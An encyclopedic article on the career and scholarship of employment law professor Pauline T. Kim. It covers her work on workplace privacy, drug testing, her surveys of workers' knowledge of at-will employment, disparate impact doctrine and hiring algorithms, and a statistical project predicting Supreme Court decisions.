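# Pauline T. Kim: Career and Work in Employment Law

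## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Pauline T. Kim is a scholar of US employment law who has taught at Washington University in St. Louis since 1994 and is now its Daniel Noyes Kirby Professor of Law. She has written on workers' privacy, job security, discrimination at work and how judges decide cases. Her current research, according to her WashU Law profile, concerns the use of AI to make important decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

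US employers now use software to score résumés and to monitor and rate their staff, but Congress has passed no statute that deals fully with the risks. A rejected applicant who suspects bias must rely mostly on older civil rights law. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against employment discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she calls that older law one of the few tools available for holding automated hiring systems accountable. Since about 2015, Kim has studied how far a 1964 statute applies to computer models. Before that, she sued employers on behalf of workers, surveyed workers about their rights and studied the EEOC's lawsuits.

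### Education and clerkship

Kim studied at Harvard and Radcliffe Colleges (Radcliffe was Harvard's college for women) and received an A.B. in Social Studies, summa cum laude, in June 1984. Her 2019 CV from Washington University School of Law lists an honors thesis on immigrants and insane asylums in nineteenth-century Massachusetts. Wikipedia's article on Kim misnames her degree, but her CV and the law school's profile both give it as an A.B., Harvard's form of the B.A.

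Kim spent 1984–85 at New College, Oxford, as a Henry Fellow, studying jurisprudence and political and moral philosophy. She then attended Harvard Law School and received a J.D., the standard US law degree, magna cum laude in June 1988. While in law school, she taught Harvard undergraduates, first in an introductory seminar on social theory and then, in fall 1987, as a teaching fellow for the course "Justice".

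From September 1988 to August 1989 Kim clerked in San Francisco for Judge Cecil F. Poole of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal trial courts in the western states. A clerk does legal research for a judge and helps draft opinions, usually for a year or so after law school.

### Legal aid practice

Kim stayed in San Francisco and in October 1989 joined the Employment Law Center of the city's Legal Aid Society, which represented low-income workers and is now called Legal Aid at Work. She spent her first year in a post named after Félix Velarde-Muñoz (she lists it as an internship, the law school as a fellowship), then worked as a staff attorney until June 1994. According to *Kim named associate dean at law school*, a notice from the university's news service, The Source, she litigated cases of race, sex and disability discrimination, racial and sexual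 harassment, and unlawful working conditions.

Outside the office, she sat on the legal committee of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and served as an alternate on the board of California Rural Legal Assistance. In 1990 she wrote her first law review article, on drug tests by employers, with Edward M. Chen and John M. True.

### The law behind the cases

The rules that determined whether a dismissed worker had a case also recur throughout Kim's later scholarship. The starting point is at-will employment, the US default rule that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for no reason. For example, a café owner may dismiss a reliable cook because the owner dislikes the cook's singing. "The employer does not have to provide a good reason," Kim explained in *Brave New Workplace*, a profile published in The Source around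 2011. Most non-union employees work on these terms, so a dismissed worker who wants to sue has to find an exception to the rule.

One of the most important employment laws is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. For example, a café owner may not dismiss a cook for being Muslim.

A worker can prove a violation of Title VII by showing disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a warehouse manager turns down a woman because he wants only men on the loading dock. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. For example, a warehouse might make every applicant lift 50 kilograms, a test that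 far more women than men fail, for a job in which nobody lifts more than 15. The employer may never have meant to keep women out. This makes disparate impact especially useful against hiring software, since an applicant can rarely show that anyone intended a computer model to discriminate.

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *The Constitutionalization of Disparate Impact*, a comment on a lecture by the legal scholar Owen Fiss, explains that the Court was interpreting Title VII and not the Constitution, which permits government action with a racially uneven effect if it has no discriminatory purpose. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that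 defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's purpose comparably well and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The federal government now disputes much of this. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, released an opinion on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. According to Morenoff (2026), the opinion concluded that the doctrine in its current form conflicts with the Supreme Court's most recent Title VII decision. It proposed a narrower version that could survive. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. They would also need specific evidence of an available alternative that does less harm and works equally well.

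The opinion reflects a worry that employers will hire by race to avoid lawsuits. *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* adds another argument against the disparate impact doctrine, that nearly every employer is open to suit because it is hard to think of any real job qualification that does not disadvantage some group.

Kim and Olatunde C. Johnson of Columbia Law School replied in November 2026 with an essay for *Texas Law Review Online*. In the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the Office of Legal Counsel misdescribed how the standard of proof works, and that the statute does not require an employer's workforce to match the racial makeup of the population. They add that the office gave no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate,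 and that its opinions do not bind the courts. In an op-ed for The Hill, Kim also criticized the administration's efforts to weaken the doctrine, according to WashU Law's *Daniel Noyes Kirby Professor of Law Pauline Kim Authors Op-Ed*.

Kim and Johnson have the stronger argument on the standard of proof. A statistical gap is enough to begin a case but not to decide it, because an employer can defend the requirement by justifying it. This defense weakens the complaint that almost everything is presumptively illegal, but does not fully answer it, because mounting the defense costs money and a cautious employer might prefer to adjust its numbers. How often employers do so is a question of fact that neither the statute nor the Constitution can settle.

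### Posts at Washington University

Kim moved to St. Louis in August 1994 as an associate professor and became a full professor in 1999. She has taught employment law there from the start, along with civil procedure, employment discrimination and a seminar on courts and judicial decision-making. She spent the fall of 2004 as a visiting professor at Vanderbilt Law School.

In 2007–08 Kim was WashU Law's first John S. Lehmann Research Professor. From 2008 to 2010 she served as associate dean for research and faculty development, coordinating conferences and workshops and helping untenured colleagues with their scholarship. Since 2019 she has also held a courtesy professorship in sociology. For some years she directed the Center for Empirical Research in the Law, which Christina L. Boyd now runs, according to the school's faculty directory.

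Her two remaining titles, the Charles Nagel Chair (2010–16) and the Kirby Professorship (since 2016), are named professorships, senior posts that carry the name of a donor or of someone the donor wished to honor. The university usually invests the gift and spends the income on the holder's salary or research. A chair's title need not match the holder's main field. Kim is an employment lawyer, but the Nagel Chair was in "Constitutional Law and Political Science".

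Kim's CV lists her as holding the Nagel Chair continuously from 2010 to 2016, but The Source's *Law professor Martin installed as Nagel Chair* reported that the university installed the political scientist Andrew D. Martin in a chair of the same name in 2013. Martin is now the university's chancellor, and his biography in Washington University in St. Louis' *Andrew D. Martin, PhD ’98, ex officio* also lists the chair among his former posts, which confirms the report.

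Kim probably held a Nagel professorship throughout, but not always under the full title. The university's profile of about 2011 lists her as Nagel Professor of Constitutional Law and Political Science. An undated Washington University School of Law faculty list from Nancy Staudt's time as dean gives her title as just "Charles Nagel Professor of Law". The same list includes other Nagel professors in public interest law, in international and comparative law, and in employment and labor law. With so many similar titles in use, Kim could have given up the constitutional law chair to Martin, kept a plain Nagel professorship, and later put the whole period under one heading on her CV, though the titles are the only evidence for this.

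The university has also been inconsistent about Kim's chair titles. On *Pauline Kim*, its page about her for journalists on The Source, some press stories about the coronavirus pandemic use her Nagel title and others her Kirby title, though by her own dates she had changed chairs years before. A later faculty list from Washington University School of Law shows David Law in the constitutional law chair. Boyd now holds that chair, and Kim served on her dissertation committee in 2009.

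Kim's present chair is named for Daniel Noyes Kirby, a St. Louis lawyer. He was born in Connecticut in 1864, according to the Missouri Historical Society's *Bench and Bar of Missouri Scrapbooks*. The Source's *Two professorships awarded in School of Law* reports that he earned a bachelor's degree from Washington University in 1886 and a law degree in 1888, then practiced for 57 years, during which he also lectured in the university's law department and sat on the body that preceded its board of trustees. He went into partnership with Charles Nagel in 1894, according to *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Nagel. Nagel later served as President Taft's secretary of commerce and labor.

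Kirby left money to the university, but the gifts on record honor his partner, Nagel. A 1945 bequest established the Nagel Chair of Constitutional Law and Political Science, and Kirby's estate also made possible the Nagel professorship in public interest law. Neither account of these gifts mentions the Kirby Professorship, so it is unclear whether the same estate paid for it. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and of ethics in medicine, held the Kirby title before Kim.

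### The casebook, the Restatement and honors

Kim, Marion Crain and Michael Selmi wrote *Work Law: Cases and Materials* (2005), a casebook, the type of textbook US law schools use, with edited court decisions, notes and questions. New editions followed in 2010 and 2015, and Brishen Rogers joined the three authors for the fourth. Kim dates that edition to 2020 on her 2021 CV from Washington University School of Law. The law school's profile of her has 2015, evidently by confusion with the third edition. The fifth edition, of 1,044 pages, was due in July 2025, according to the page on Kim from its publisher, Carolina Academic Press. Crain and Kim also wrote a 2013 article on teaching the subject, "A Holistic Approach to Teaching Work Law".

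The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, elected Kim a member in 2000. From 2002 to 2015 she was an adviser on the Institute's Restatement of Employment Law. Advisers review drafts of a restatement, which is a systematic summary of rules that judges have developed case by case. Courts need not follow restatements, but they often cite them.

In 2009 she and Catherine Fisk also co-wrote a section of the Labor Law Group's outside commentary on the draft. The group, an association of scholars in the field, was commenting on the proposed chapter about wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. The rule against such discharge is another exception to at-will employment. In many states, a worker can sue after being fired for, say, refusing to lie under oath.

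Kim served as co-president of the Society for Empirical Legal Studies in 2014–15. At Washington University she won the David M. Becker Professor of the Year award in 2016 and 2019 and a Founders Day Distinguished Faculty Award in 2021. Her papers on algorithms have also won prizes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society, elected her as one of 250 new members in 2024, according to WashU Law's *Professor Pauline Kim Elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences*. Her entry in the Academy's directory, *Pauline T. Kim*, lists her under social and behavioral sciences, with law as her specialty.

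## Research on employee privacy

Kim's first article was about drug tests, and workplace privacy remained one of her main subjects for more than two decades. Under US law, a private employer can demand a urine sample or search its workers' bags, and most workers who refuse can legally be fired.

### Why private-sector workers have little protection

The US Constitution limits searches by the government, including those it conducts as an employer. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a doctor at a state hospital challenged his employer's search of his office. Every member of the Supreme Court agreed that the doctor could reasonably expect privacy in his desk and file cabinets. A doctor at a private hospital would usually have no such claim. In *Privacy Rights, Public Policy, and the Employment Relationship* (1996), Kim notes that only a few states, including California and Hawaii, apply a constitutional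 right of privacy directly to private parties.

Statutes protect some aspects of employee privacy. Separate federal laws regulate employers' use of lie detectors, credit reports and medical examinations. When Kim reviewed state law in 1996, at least fourteen states limited drug testing and nearly two dozen protected people who smoked off duty, but no statute covered employee privacy as a whole. US law is still piecemeal. According to *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026), federal statutes impose only limited constraints, and courts judge AI-based monitoring by general principles that predate it.

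The remaining source of privacy protection is the common law, which judges develop case by case. Nearly every state lets people sue for invasion of privacy, and the version that matters most at work is "intrusion on seclusion". The plaintiff must show that someone intruded on something private in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. For example, courts have allowed claims over a search of an employee's locker and purse, and over a supervisor's questions about an employee's sex life with her husband.

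Kim explains that this protection works poorly when the employer announces its plans in advance. If a warehouse tells its staff that it will start random urine tests, a worker who takes the test has arguably consented, so she may lose a later lawsuit. A worker who is fired for refusing has no privacy claim because she never underwent the intrusion, and at-will employment left the warehouse free to dismiss her.

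Courts disagreed about whether firing an employee for refusing a drug test or search could be wrongful. Richard Johnson had worked for Carpenter Technology for 23 years when the company fired him for refusing a drug and alcohol test, though it had no particular reason to suspect him. A union contract had once protected him from dismissal without just cause, but he lost that protection when he became a supervisor. A federal court in Connecticut rejected his claim that the firing violated public policy. Sarah Borse lost her job after refusing drug tests and searches of her belongings. In her case, a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law held in 1992 that a dismissal can be wrongful if it stems from a serious and highly offensive invasion of privacy.

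### Drug testing and the argument from safety

*Common Law Privacy* (Chen, Kim and True, 1990) presented the common law right of privacy as a limit on employers' power to test for drugs. It began with the Ford Motor Company, whose personnel department checked around 1920 whether workers kept their homes clean, tended their gardens and went to church. Ford often fired those who did not. Chen, Kim and True saw drug testing as an updated version of the same attitude.

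A urine test mostly detects past drug use, which may have happened at home, and does not measure whether someone is fit to work that day. It can also reveal medical facts unrelated to drugs. The Supreme Court observed in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) that urine can show whether an employee is epileptic, pregnant or diabetic.

The Court nonetheless upheld the tests in *Skinner*, because the government had a compelling interest in railroad safety and railroad workers already expected less privacy in a heavily regulated industry. Kim accepted that safety could justify an intrusion but was wary of the argument about reduced expectations. If past intrusions reduce the privacy that workers can expect, an employer could justify almost anything by introducing it gradually. She therefore read the decision as resting on the strength of the safety interest. On that reading,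 a railroad would have a much better case for testing a train driver than a payroll clerk.

### Which privacy interests should limit dismissal

In 1996 Kim moved from drug tests to the general question of which intrusions a worker should be able to refuse without losing her job. Decades of debate had produced no accepted definition of privacy, so she did not try to define it and instead looked at what the privacy tort protects and why.

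Kim draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman and the legal scholar Robert Post. Goffman wrote of "territories of the self", meaning the body, belongings, information and conversations that a person expects to control. People show respect by staying out of one another's territories and closeness by letting someone in. On this view, taking away a person's control is itself an injury, which explains why a plaintiff can sue over a camera hidden in a dressing room without proving that anyone saw her undressed.

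Kim argued that how much access to a person is proper depends on the relationship. People take jobs for a limited purpose, so they give up privacy only as far as that purpose requires. An employer can ask about education and experience and can supervise the work, but it needs a specific reason to intrude on what she called the "core" of privacy: the body and its functions, health and sexual matters, the home, and private communications such as phone calls and letters.

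An employer's reason for intruding on employees' privacy must justify the extent of the intrusion as well as its purpose. A health club can ask about a trainer's physical condition, but an office has much less reason to ask a clerk. A shop cannot put cameras in its restrooms to prevent theft. An employer also cannot abolish an expectation of privacy by announcing that it will ignore it. Kim quotes Justice Joyce Kennard of the California Supreme Court, who wrote that employees could still reasonably object to periodic strip searches even if they had advance notice.

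Kim proposed that judges look partly at constitutional cases to find out what society treats as private, even though the Constitution does not bind private employers. Twenty years later, in a 2016 article, she argued against judging public employers by what would be reasonable in the private sector. The Supreme Court had begun to do this, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Her two positions are consistent because in both she refused to let private employers' practices set the standard.

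### The market and consent

Defenders of free contracting argue that the market already protects privacy. Workers who value it will demand higher pay from intrusive employers, so a company will monitor its staff only when the benefit exceeds the extra wages. They conclude that a legal ban would hurt workers who would rather have the higher pay.

Kim argued that workers and employers rarely bargain over privacy. Applicants do not know how a company monitors its staff, and those who ask may look as if they have something to hide. Long-serving employees know more, but they would lose seniority and benefits by leaving. Some managers also invade employees' privacy to assert their own power, even when the company gains nothing. Kim did not measure how common these problems were, but she thought them common enough to make reliance on the market "largely a matter of faith". Her later surveys of workers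 tested a related assumption, that people know their legal rights when they take a job.

Kim also doubted that privacy should be bought and sold. The law sets minimum wages and safety standards that workers cannot waive, and she argued that core privacy deserves similar treatment because it is closely tied to a person's standing among others.

A second argument rests on liberty. The legal scholar Richard Epstein holds that courts should enforce what employers and workers freely agree to. In *Jennings v. Minco Technology Labs* (1989), a Texas appeals court took this approach to random drug testing. The company could fire employees who refused the tests, but the court reasoned that it threatened no unlawful invasion of privacy because it would test only those who consented.

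Kim answered that consent depends on the alternatives. A worker with rent to pay might accept a degrading search that she would refuse if the law protected her job. Courts already set aside contracts that people sign under threat of violence, so they have to decide which pressures make consent invalid. Another Texas court ignored this and reached an odd result. It treated a worker's refusal to consent "voluntarily" to a drug test as misconduct, and he lost his claim to unemployment benefits.

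Kim conceded that her objection is weaker when an employer explains its tests before hiring. A highly paid applicant who knows all the details and takes the job anyway has made something like a free choice. A motel cleaner is in a different position if she has to sign a form accepting future lie detector tests and searches of her body and car. Most applicants fall somewhere in between, and Kim offered no rule for them.

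### The public-policy route and Luck v. Southern Pacific

As a remedy, Kim proposed extending the public-policy exception to at-will employment. The leading case was *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), which concerned a worker's refusal to lie to a legislative committee. By 1996, 44 of 51 US jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) recognized some form of the exception. Courts also used it to protect workers who served on juries or claimed compensation for injuries at work.

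Some scholars explained the public policy exception to at-will employment as a way to protect third parties, a rationale that would fit privacy poorly. Kim pointed out that courts forbid firing an injured worker for claiming compensation, even though such a firing harms mainly that worker. She preferred a test from the legal scholar Paul Weiler, who asked whether the law already enforces a policy outside dismissal cases. Privacy easily passes this test, since a landlord who bugs a tenant's bedroom, for example, is liable. Under Kim's proposal, a worker fired for refusing a highly offensive intrusion could sue for damages.

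The protection would be incomplete. A worker who refuses a search has to guess whether a court will later find the search highly offensive by community standards. Kim acknowledged that those standards can also fall as people get used to intrusions.

The railroad company Southern Pacific fired Barbara Luck, a computer programmer, in 1985 after she refused an unannounced urine test. A jury awarded her about $485,000. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co.* (1990), the California Court of Appeal agreed that the state constitution's right of privacy applied in private workplaces, but held that her dismissal did not violate public policy because privacy is "by its very name, a private right, not a public one". It still upheld the award because the company had breached an implied promise of good faith and fair dealing.

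Kim wrote a chapter on the case in 2006, but she had already criticized the decision in her 1996 article. Kim argued that privacy belongs to individuals, but that the community sets its boundaries and has an interest in enforcing them. The court had also concluded that Luck and the railroad could lawfully have agreed to the test. Kim called this reasoning circular, since the validity of such an agreement was the point in dispute. In *Semore v. Pool*, decided the same year as Luck's case, another California appeals court held that the same constitutional right could support a claim for wrongful discharge.

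The *Luck* court also reasoned that the right could not be firmly established because the public was still arguing about drug testing. Kim replied that people also argue about the limits of free speech without doubting that the right exists. Her criticisms expose gaps in the court's reasoning, but they do not show that every programmer should be free to refuse a test. That depends on how a court weighs the employer's need for the test against the intrusion on the employee's privacy.

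The implied promise of good faith, Luck's alternative ground, was also becoming less useful to other workers because courts were retreating from it. The American Law Institute later came close to Kim's solution. A draft chapter of its *Restatement Third, Employment Law*, on which she advised, made employers liable for unlawful intrusions on employees' seclusion. The final version, published in 2015, also treats firing someone for refusing a wrongful intrusion as wrongful discharge.

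### Genetic information

Genetic tests can indicate that a healthy worker has a raised risk of an illness she may never develop. An employer might then turn her away to avoid future absences or insurance costs, even if she does the job well.

Kim published "Genetic Discrimination, Genetic Privacy" in 2002, six years before Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). In 2010, she wrote about the new law and argued that a ban on discrimination was unlikely to be enough by itself. She considered strong privacy rules key to keeping employers from misusing genetic information, but warned that regulators would find it difficult to stop the flow of that information completely.

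A rejected applicant may never find out that a test result counted against her, let alone prove it. A privacy rule has a practical advantage over a ban on discrimination because it limits the collection of information, and so applies before anyone has to prove a motive. The privacy rule is less useful when an employer learns of a family illness by accident, so the ban on discrimination still matters. Areheart (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, likewise found GINA more valuable as a privacy law than its critics had recognized, even if it had not calmed fears about genetic testing.

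### Unions and individual lawsuits

Legal rights also depend on who enforces them. *Collective and Individual Approaches to Protecting Employee Privacy* (Kim, 2006) compared union challenges to drug testing in the late 1980s and the 1990s with cases that workers brought alone. Unions were far more likely to contest a whole testing program on behalf of the workforce. Individuals mostly sued after an employer had applied its policy to them. They occasionally won damages but seldom tried to stop the testing in advance.

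In describing the harm, unions usually emphasized job security, while individuals more often complained of injury to their dignity, through claims such as invasion of privacy or defamation. The unions' broader approach depended on favorable law and bargaining conditions, and over time unions too focused more on particular workers.

Kim concluded that individual rights cannot simply replace collective action, but left open how to combine them and called for more empirical research. Her findings also point to a limit of her own 1996 proposal. A wrongful discharge suit can compensate one worker but leave the testing program in place. Kim had expected the threat of such suits to push employers toward less intrusive methods, but that threat gives workers much less control than negotiating the program before it starts. But barely a tenth of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the mid-1990s,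 so most had no union to negotiate for them.

### Electronic messages and speech

Employers can use email and other electronic messages to learn what workers think and whom they talk to, as well as what they produce. *Electronic Privacy and Employee Speech* (Kim, 2012) is concerned mainly with what people will stop saying if employers can read their messages. The law gave electronic communications little protection from employers, even as it increasingly protected workers from reprisals for speaking collectively, helping enforce workplace rules or reporting wrongdoing.

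Kim argued that these two developments conflicted, because people often need to test ideas in private before they speak publicly. For example, nurses who suspect that their hospital is falsifying records might first email one another to compare what they have seen. If managers read the emails, the nurses may never make the report that the law would have protected. Kim concluded that employees may need some privacy at work to speak out in the ways the law encourages.

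How often monitoring silences people is an empirical question, but the argument adds to Kim's reply to the *Luck* court because patients also benefit if private conversations lead nurses to expose falsified records. Employers have interests in reading messages too, including productivity and preventing theft. Kim's 1996 test would allow them to pursue those interests, but a general wish for efficiency would not justify intercepting purely private conversations.

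### Information unrelated to the job

Kim told The Source around 2011 that employees often have "a false sense" that their personal lives are off-limits to employers, who can in fact look into them and base decisions on what they find. Her privacy articles all concern when an employer may collect or use information that is not about job performance.

Kim argued in 1996 that an employer intruding on the core of privacy needs a specific business reason and may go no further than that reason requires. The limits are less clear for ordinary facts outside that core. Kim noted even then that computers allowed companies to compile records of employees' finances, buying habits and life off duty. A seemingly harmless shopping record might suggest that a worker is pregnant, and an employer would have trouble justifying a direct question about pregnancy. Kim returned to this difficulty in her work on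 data mining.

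## Surveys of workers and statistical studies of courts

In August 1996, Kim began collecting figures on how much workers know when they take a job, which her privacy article of that year did not include. With a grant from the Fund for Labor Relations Studies, she asked unemployed people in St. Louis when an employer may legally fire someone.

### The economic defense of at-will employment

Richard Epstein, whose views on consent Kim disputed in earlier work, published the classic economic defense of at-will employment in 1984. The at-will rule is a default, so a worker and an employer can agree instead that the employer needs "just cause" to fire the worker, such as poor work. Most unionized workers have this protection, but few others do. From this, Epstein inferred that the at-will rule suits both sides, reasoning that people do not routinely accept deals that leave them worse off. He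 also argued that the rule is cheap to administer and that it discourages abuse, because workers can quit and a harsh employer gets a bad reputation.

Workers' failure to ask for job security is evidence that they don't want it only if they know the at-will rule. Epstein thought they did, because the phrase "at will" is short and clear. In *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (1997), Kim pointed out that a worker who thinks the law already forbids unfair dismissal has no reason to ask for a guarantee against it, or to accept lower pay in return for one.

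Earlier research had not settled the question. J. Hoult Verkerke surveyed employers in five states and found that 52% contracted expressly for at-will employment, 33% specified nothing and 15% promised just cause. He took these figures as evidence of what employers and workers preferred. Kim replied that the figures did not explain why workers had accepted the contracts. Another study had found people's beliefs about dismissal procedures fairly accurate, but its respondents were business students and lawyers who filled in the survey as part of related coursework.

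### The St. Louis survey

Kim surveyed people filing claims for unemployment insurance at six state offices. She wanted active job seekers because they have more influence than settled employees on the terms employers must offer. Of the 398 people approached, 337 completed the written questionnaire.

The first part described eight dismissals and asked whether each was lawful. The instructions ruled out discrimination, union representation and any agreement about the terms of the job. They also told respondents to answer as they thought a court would rule, not as they would like it to rule.

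| Reason for the dismissal | Missouri law | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| To hire someone cheaper for the same job | Lawful | 82.2% |
| Unsatisfactory work | Lawful | 7.7% |
| Telling a supervisor about a colleague's theft | Lawful | 79.2% |
| Mistaken belief that the worker stole money | Lawful | 87.2% |
| Reporting fire-code violations to a government agency | Unlawful | 8.9% |
| Lack of work | Lawful | 18.7% |
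| Personal dislike | Lawful | 89.0% |
| Refusing to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 10.4% |

Respondents did not answer at random, but tended to call a dismissal unlawful if it was unfair. Their average score was 51%, about what guessing would produce. Kim set aside the two questions about poor work and lack of work, which are good reasons for dismissal under either rule. On the other six, the average fell to 40%, and fewer than 10% of respondents answered more than half correctly. By far the most common score was two out of six, which 63% of respondents received and which a person would get by marking all six dismissals unlawful.

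The wording of the personal dislike question may have raised its error rate a little. In that scenario, the supervisor fires a worker accused of dishonesty, knowing that the accusation is false, and some respondents may have reacted to the accusation. The question about hiring someone cheaper involved no accusation, and 82% still got it wrong.

Kim then tested whether an employer's own statements changed respondents' views. She described a company that replaces a satisfactory worker with a cheaper one. In one version, the company's manual reserved the right to fire anyone "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Among respondents who had thought such a dismissal unlawful, 74% still thought so after reading this. In another version, the manual promised dismissal only for "just and sufficient cause". Of the 60 respondents who had known that the dismissal was lawful, 58% now decided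 that the company would be breaking the law. They were mistaken, because Missouri courts do not treat such manuals as binding contracts.

Education helped only modestly. The graduate group, only 18 people with some graduate study, averaged 50% on the six questions, compared with 35% for those who had not finished high school.

### Whether a few informed workers are enough

A defender of the at-will rule could accept all these results and still trust the market. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde had argued that a minority of careful shoppers can protect everyone else. A store that cannot tell which customers have compared prices has to offer all of them a competitive price. Schwartz and Wilde calculated that the market for clothes dryers might work well even if only a third of buyers shopped around.

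Kim answered that fewer than 10% of her respondents were informed, even if "informed" meant only doing better than chance on the six questions. Job security is also harder to compare than the price of a dryer, because a worker has to know both the law and how a particular company treats its staff. Unlike a shopper, who can always visit another store, a worker who keeps looking may lose the offer she has.

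Kim's point that jobs are hard to compare is stronger than her numerical one. As she noted, the one-third figure came from assumed costs and prices for dryers, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for jobs. The labor market is also divided into many separate markets, so even if most engineers knew the law, their knowledge would do little to help janitors, who apply for different jobs.

### The case for a just-cause default

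Kim concluded that the evidence favored making just cause the default. An employer that wanted to fire at will would then have to say so and bargain for it. Under the existing rule, an employer that knows the law gains by keeping quiet, because workers do not demand extra pay for a risk they are unaware of. A just-cause default would be what the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner call a "penalty default," a rule that deliberately disfavors the better-informed side so that it must reveal what it knows to get different terms. Kim added that respect for free choice also supports this default, since workers can hardly be said to choose a rule they do not know about.

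Kim's results pointed to a problem with a just-cause default. If most people disbelieve a plain disclaimer, an employer could opt out of the default with one sentence in a manual, without its workers realizing it. Courts could demand clear proof that a worker understood what she was giving up, but the harder it is to opt out, the closer the default comes to a compulsory rule. Kim did not think her evidence could justify a compulsory rule on economic grounds, because nobody had shown that it would be more efficient. In *Employees don't understand legal rights in firings*, a university news release about the study, Ann Nicholson also reported that Kim stopped short of recommending a just-cause standard.

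The sample left out people looking for their first job and those who had changed jobs without claiming benefits, and it probably included too few well-paid workers. Kim recognized that the sample could bias the results in either direction, because losing a job might teach people the law, while people who already knew the law might be better at avoiding dismissal. Some respondents may also have given the answer they wished were true, despite the instructions.

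### The follow-up in New York and California

In *Norms, learning, and law* (1999), Kim added surveys from New York and California. The three states make different exceptions to the at-will rule. California courts, for example, readily enforced general promises of job security that Missouri courts rejected. The answers were nonetheless remarkably similar. In *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (2002), Cynthia Estlund of Columbia Law School gives the shares who thought a dismissal for personal dislike unlawful: 91.7% in Missouri, 88.1% in California and 90.6% in New York. (The Missouri figure is higher than the original 89% apparently because it excludes people who skipped the question.)

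Kim also found that people who had been fired, had belonged to a union, had hired and fired others or had worked for many years were not significantly more accurate than others. This weakens the argument that workers learn the rule from experience. It also reduces the concern about the St. Louis sample, since job loss does not seem to have much effect on what people know. In a national survey by Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers, which Estlund cites, 83% of respondents likewise thought it unlawful to fire someone "for no reason".

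Kim proposed that workers confuse fairness with law. Employers usually have a reason when they fire someone, and most people think they should, so workers assume the law requires one. Once they believe this, they notice evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. The theory explains why answers barely varied among three states with different laws, since workers in all three could share the same idea of fairness.

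### Estlund's response

Estlund found Kim's explanation persuasive and added two of her own. First, the standard disclaimer is too broad. It says that an employer may fire people for "any reason", but the law forbids discrimination, and a worker who knows this may dismiss the whole sentence as bluster.

Second, employers often behave as if they needed just cause. Estlund cited a study by the research organization RAND, which put the direct cost of wrongful-dismissal law at about $100 per termination but found that employers limited hiring as if the cost were a hundred times higher. She warned that the study might overstate the effect, but thought employers clearly exaggerated the danger. Many had set up internal hearings where workers could contest a dismissal, while stating in their handbooks that they needed no reason to dismiss anyone. A worker who sees colleagues get a hearing might reasonably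 conclude that the company has to justify firing them.

Estlund objected that this misunderstanding lets employers "have it both ways", because they get the benefits of a workforce that feels secure and can still fire people at will. She argued that a weak just-cause default would change almost nothing, since most employers already use disclaimers. She preferred a right to just cause that workers could give up only if they understood what they were losing. She conceded that a worker who needs the job may have no real choice about signing away the right. But the employer would have to give up either its power to fire at will or the benefit of workers' mistaken sense of security.

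Montana is still the only state to have replaced the at-will rule in general, but some workers elsewhere have won just-cause laws. A 2022 report by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, lists parking lot workers in Philadelphia in 2019 and fast-food workers in New York City in 2020.

### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

Kim next worked with Theodore Ruger, another law professor, and the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn to compare a statistical model's predictions of Supreme Court decisions with those of a group of legal experts. Before the Court heard argument in each case of its 2002–03 term, the model and the experts predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

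Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe the model. It used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together, and only six facts about each one:

- which circuit (regional federal appeals court) the case came from
- the area of law
- what type of party was appealing
- what type of party was on the other side
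- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the appealing party argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The team used these to build eleven classification trees, which are sequences of questions that end in a prediction. Two trees predicted whether the Court would be unanimous, one for a liberal result and one for a conservative result. If neither predicted unanimity, or if they contradicted each other, the model used a separate tree for each justice and counted the predicted votes. Some justices' trees also used the predicted votes of their colleagues.

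The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, set out in the National Institute of Justice's *Decision Tree for Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor* (2013), had only four questions. It predicted that she would vote to reverse any liberal lower court decision. If the decision was not liberal, it predicted a vote to affirm in cases from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit. In the remaining cases, it predicted a vote to reverse if the US government was defending the lower court's decision. If another party was defending it, the tree predicted a vote to reverse in civil rights, First Amendment, economic and federalism cases, and a vote to affirm in all others.

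In *Grutter v. Bollinger* and *Gratz v. Bollinger* (both 2003), the University of Michigan's law school and undergraduate college, respectively, defended their use of race in admissions. The model used only six facts about each case, and these were the same for both, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. It was right about the college and wrong about the law school. Martin and colleagues warned against reading causes into the trees, which recorded patterns in her votes and not her reasons.

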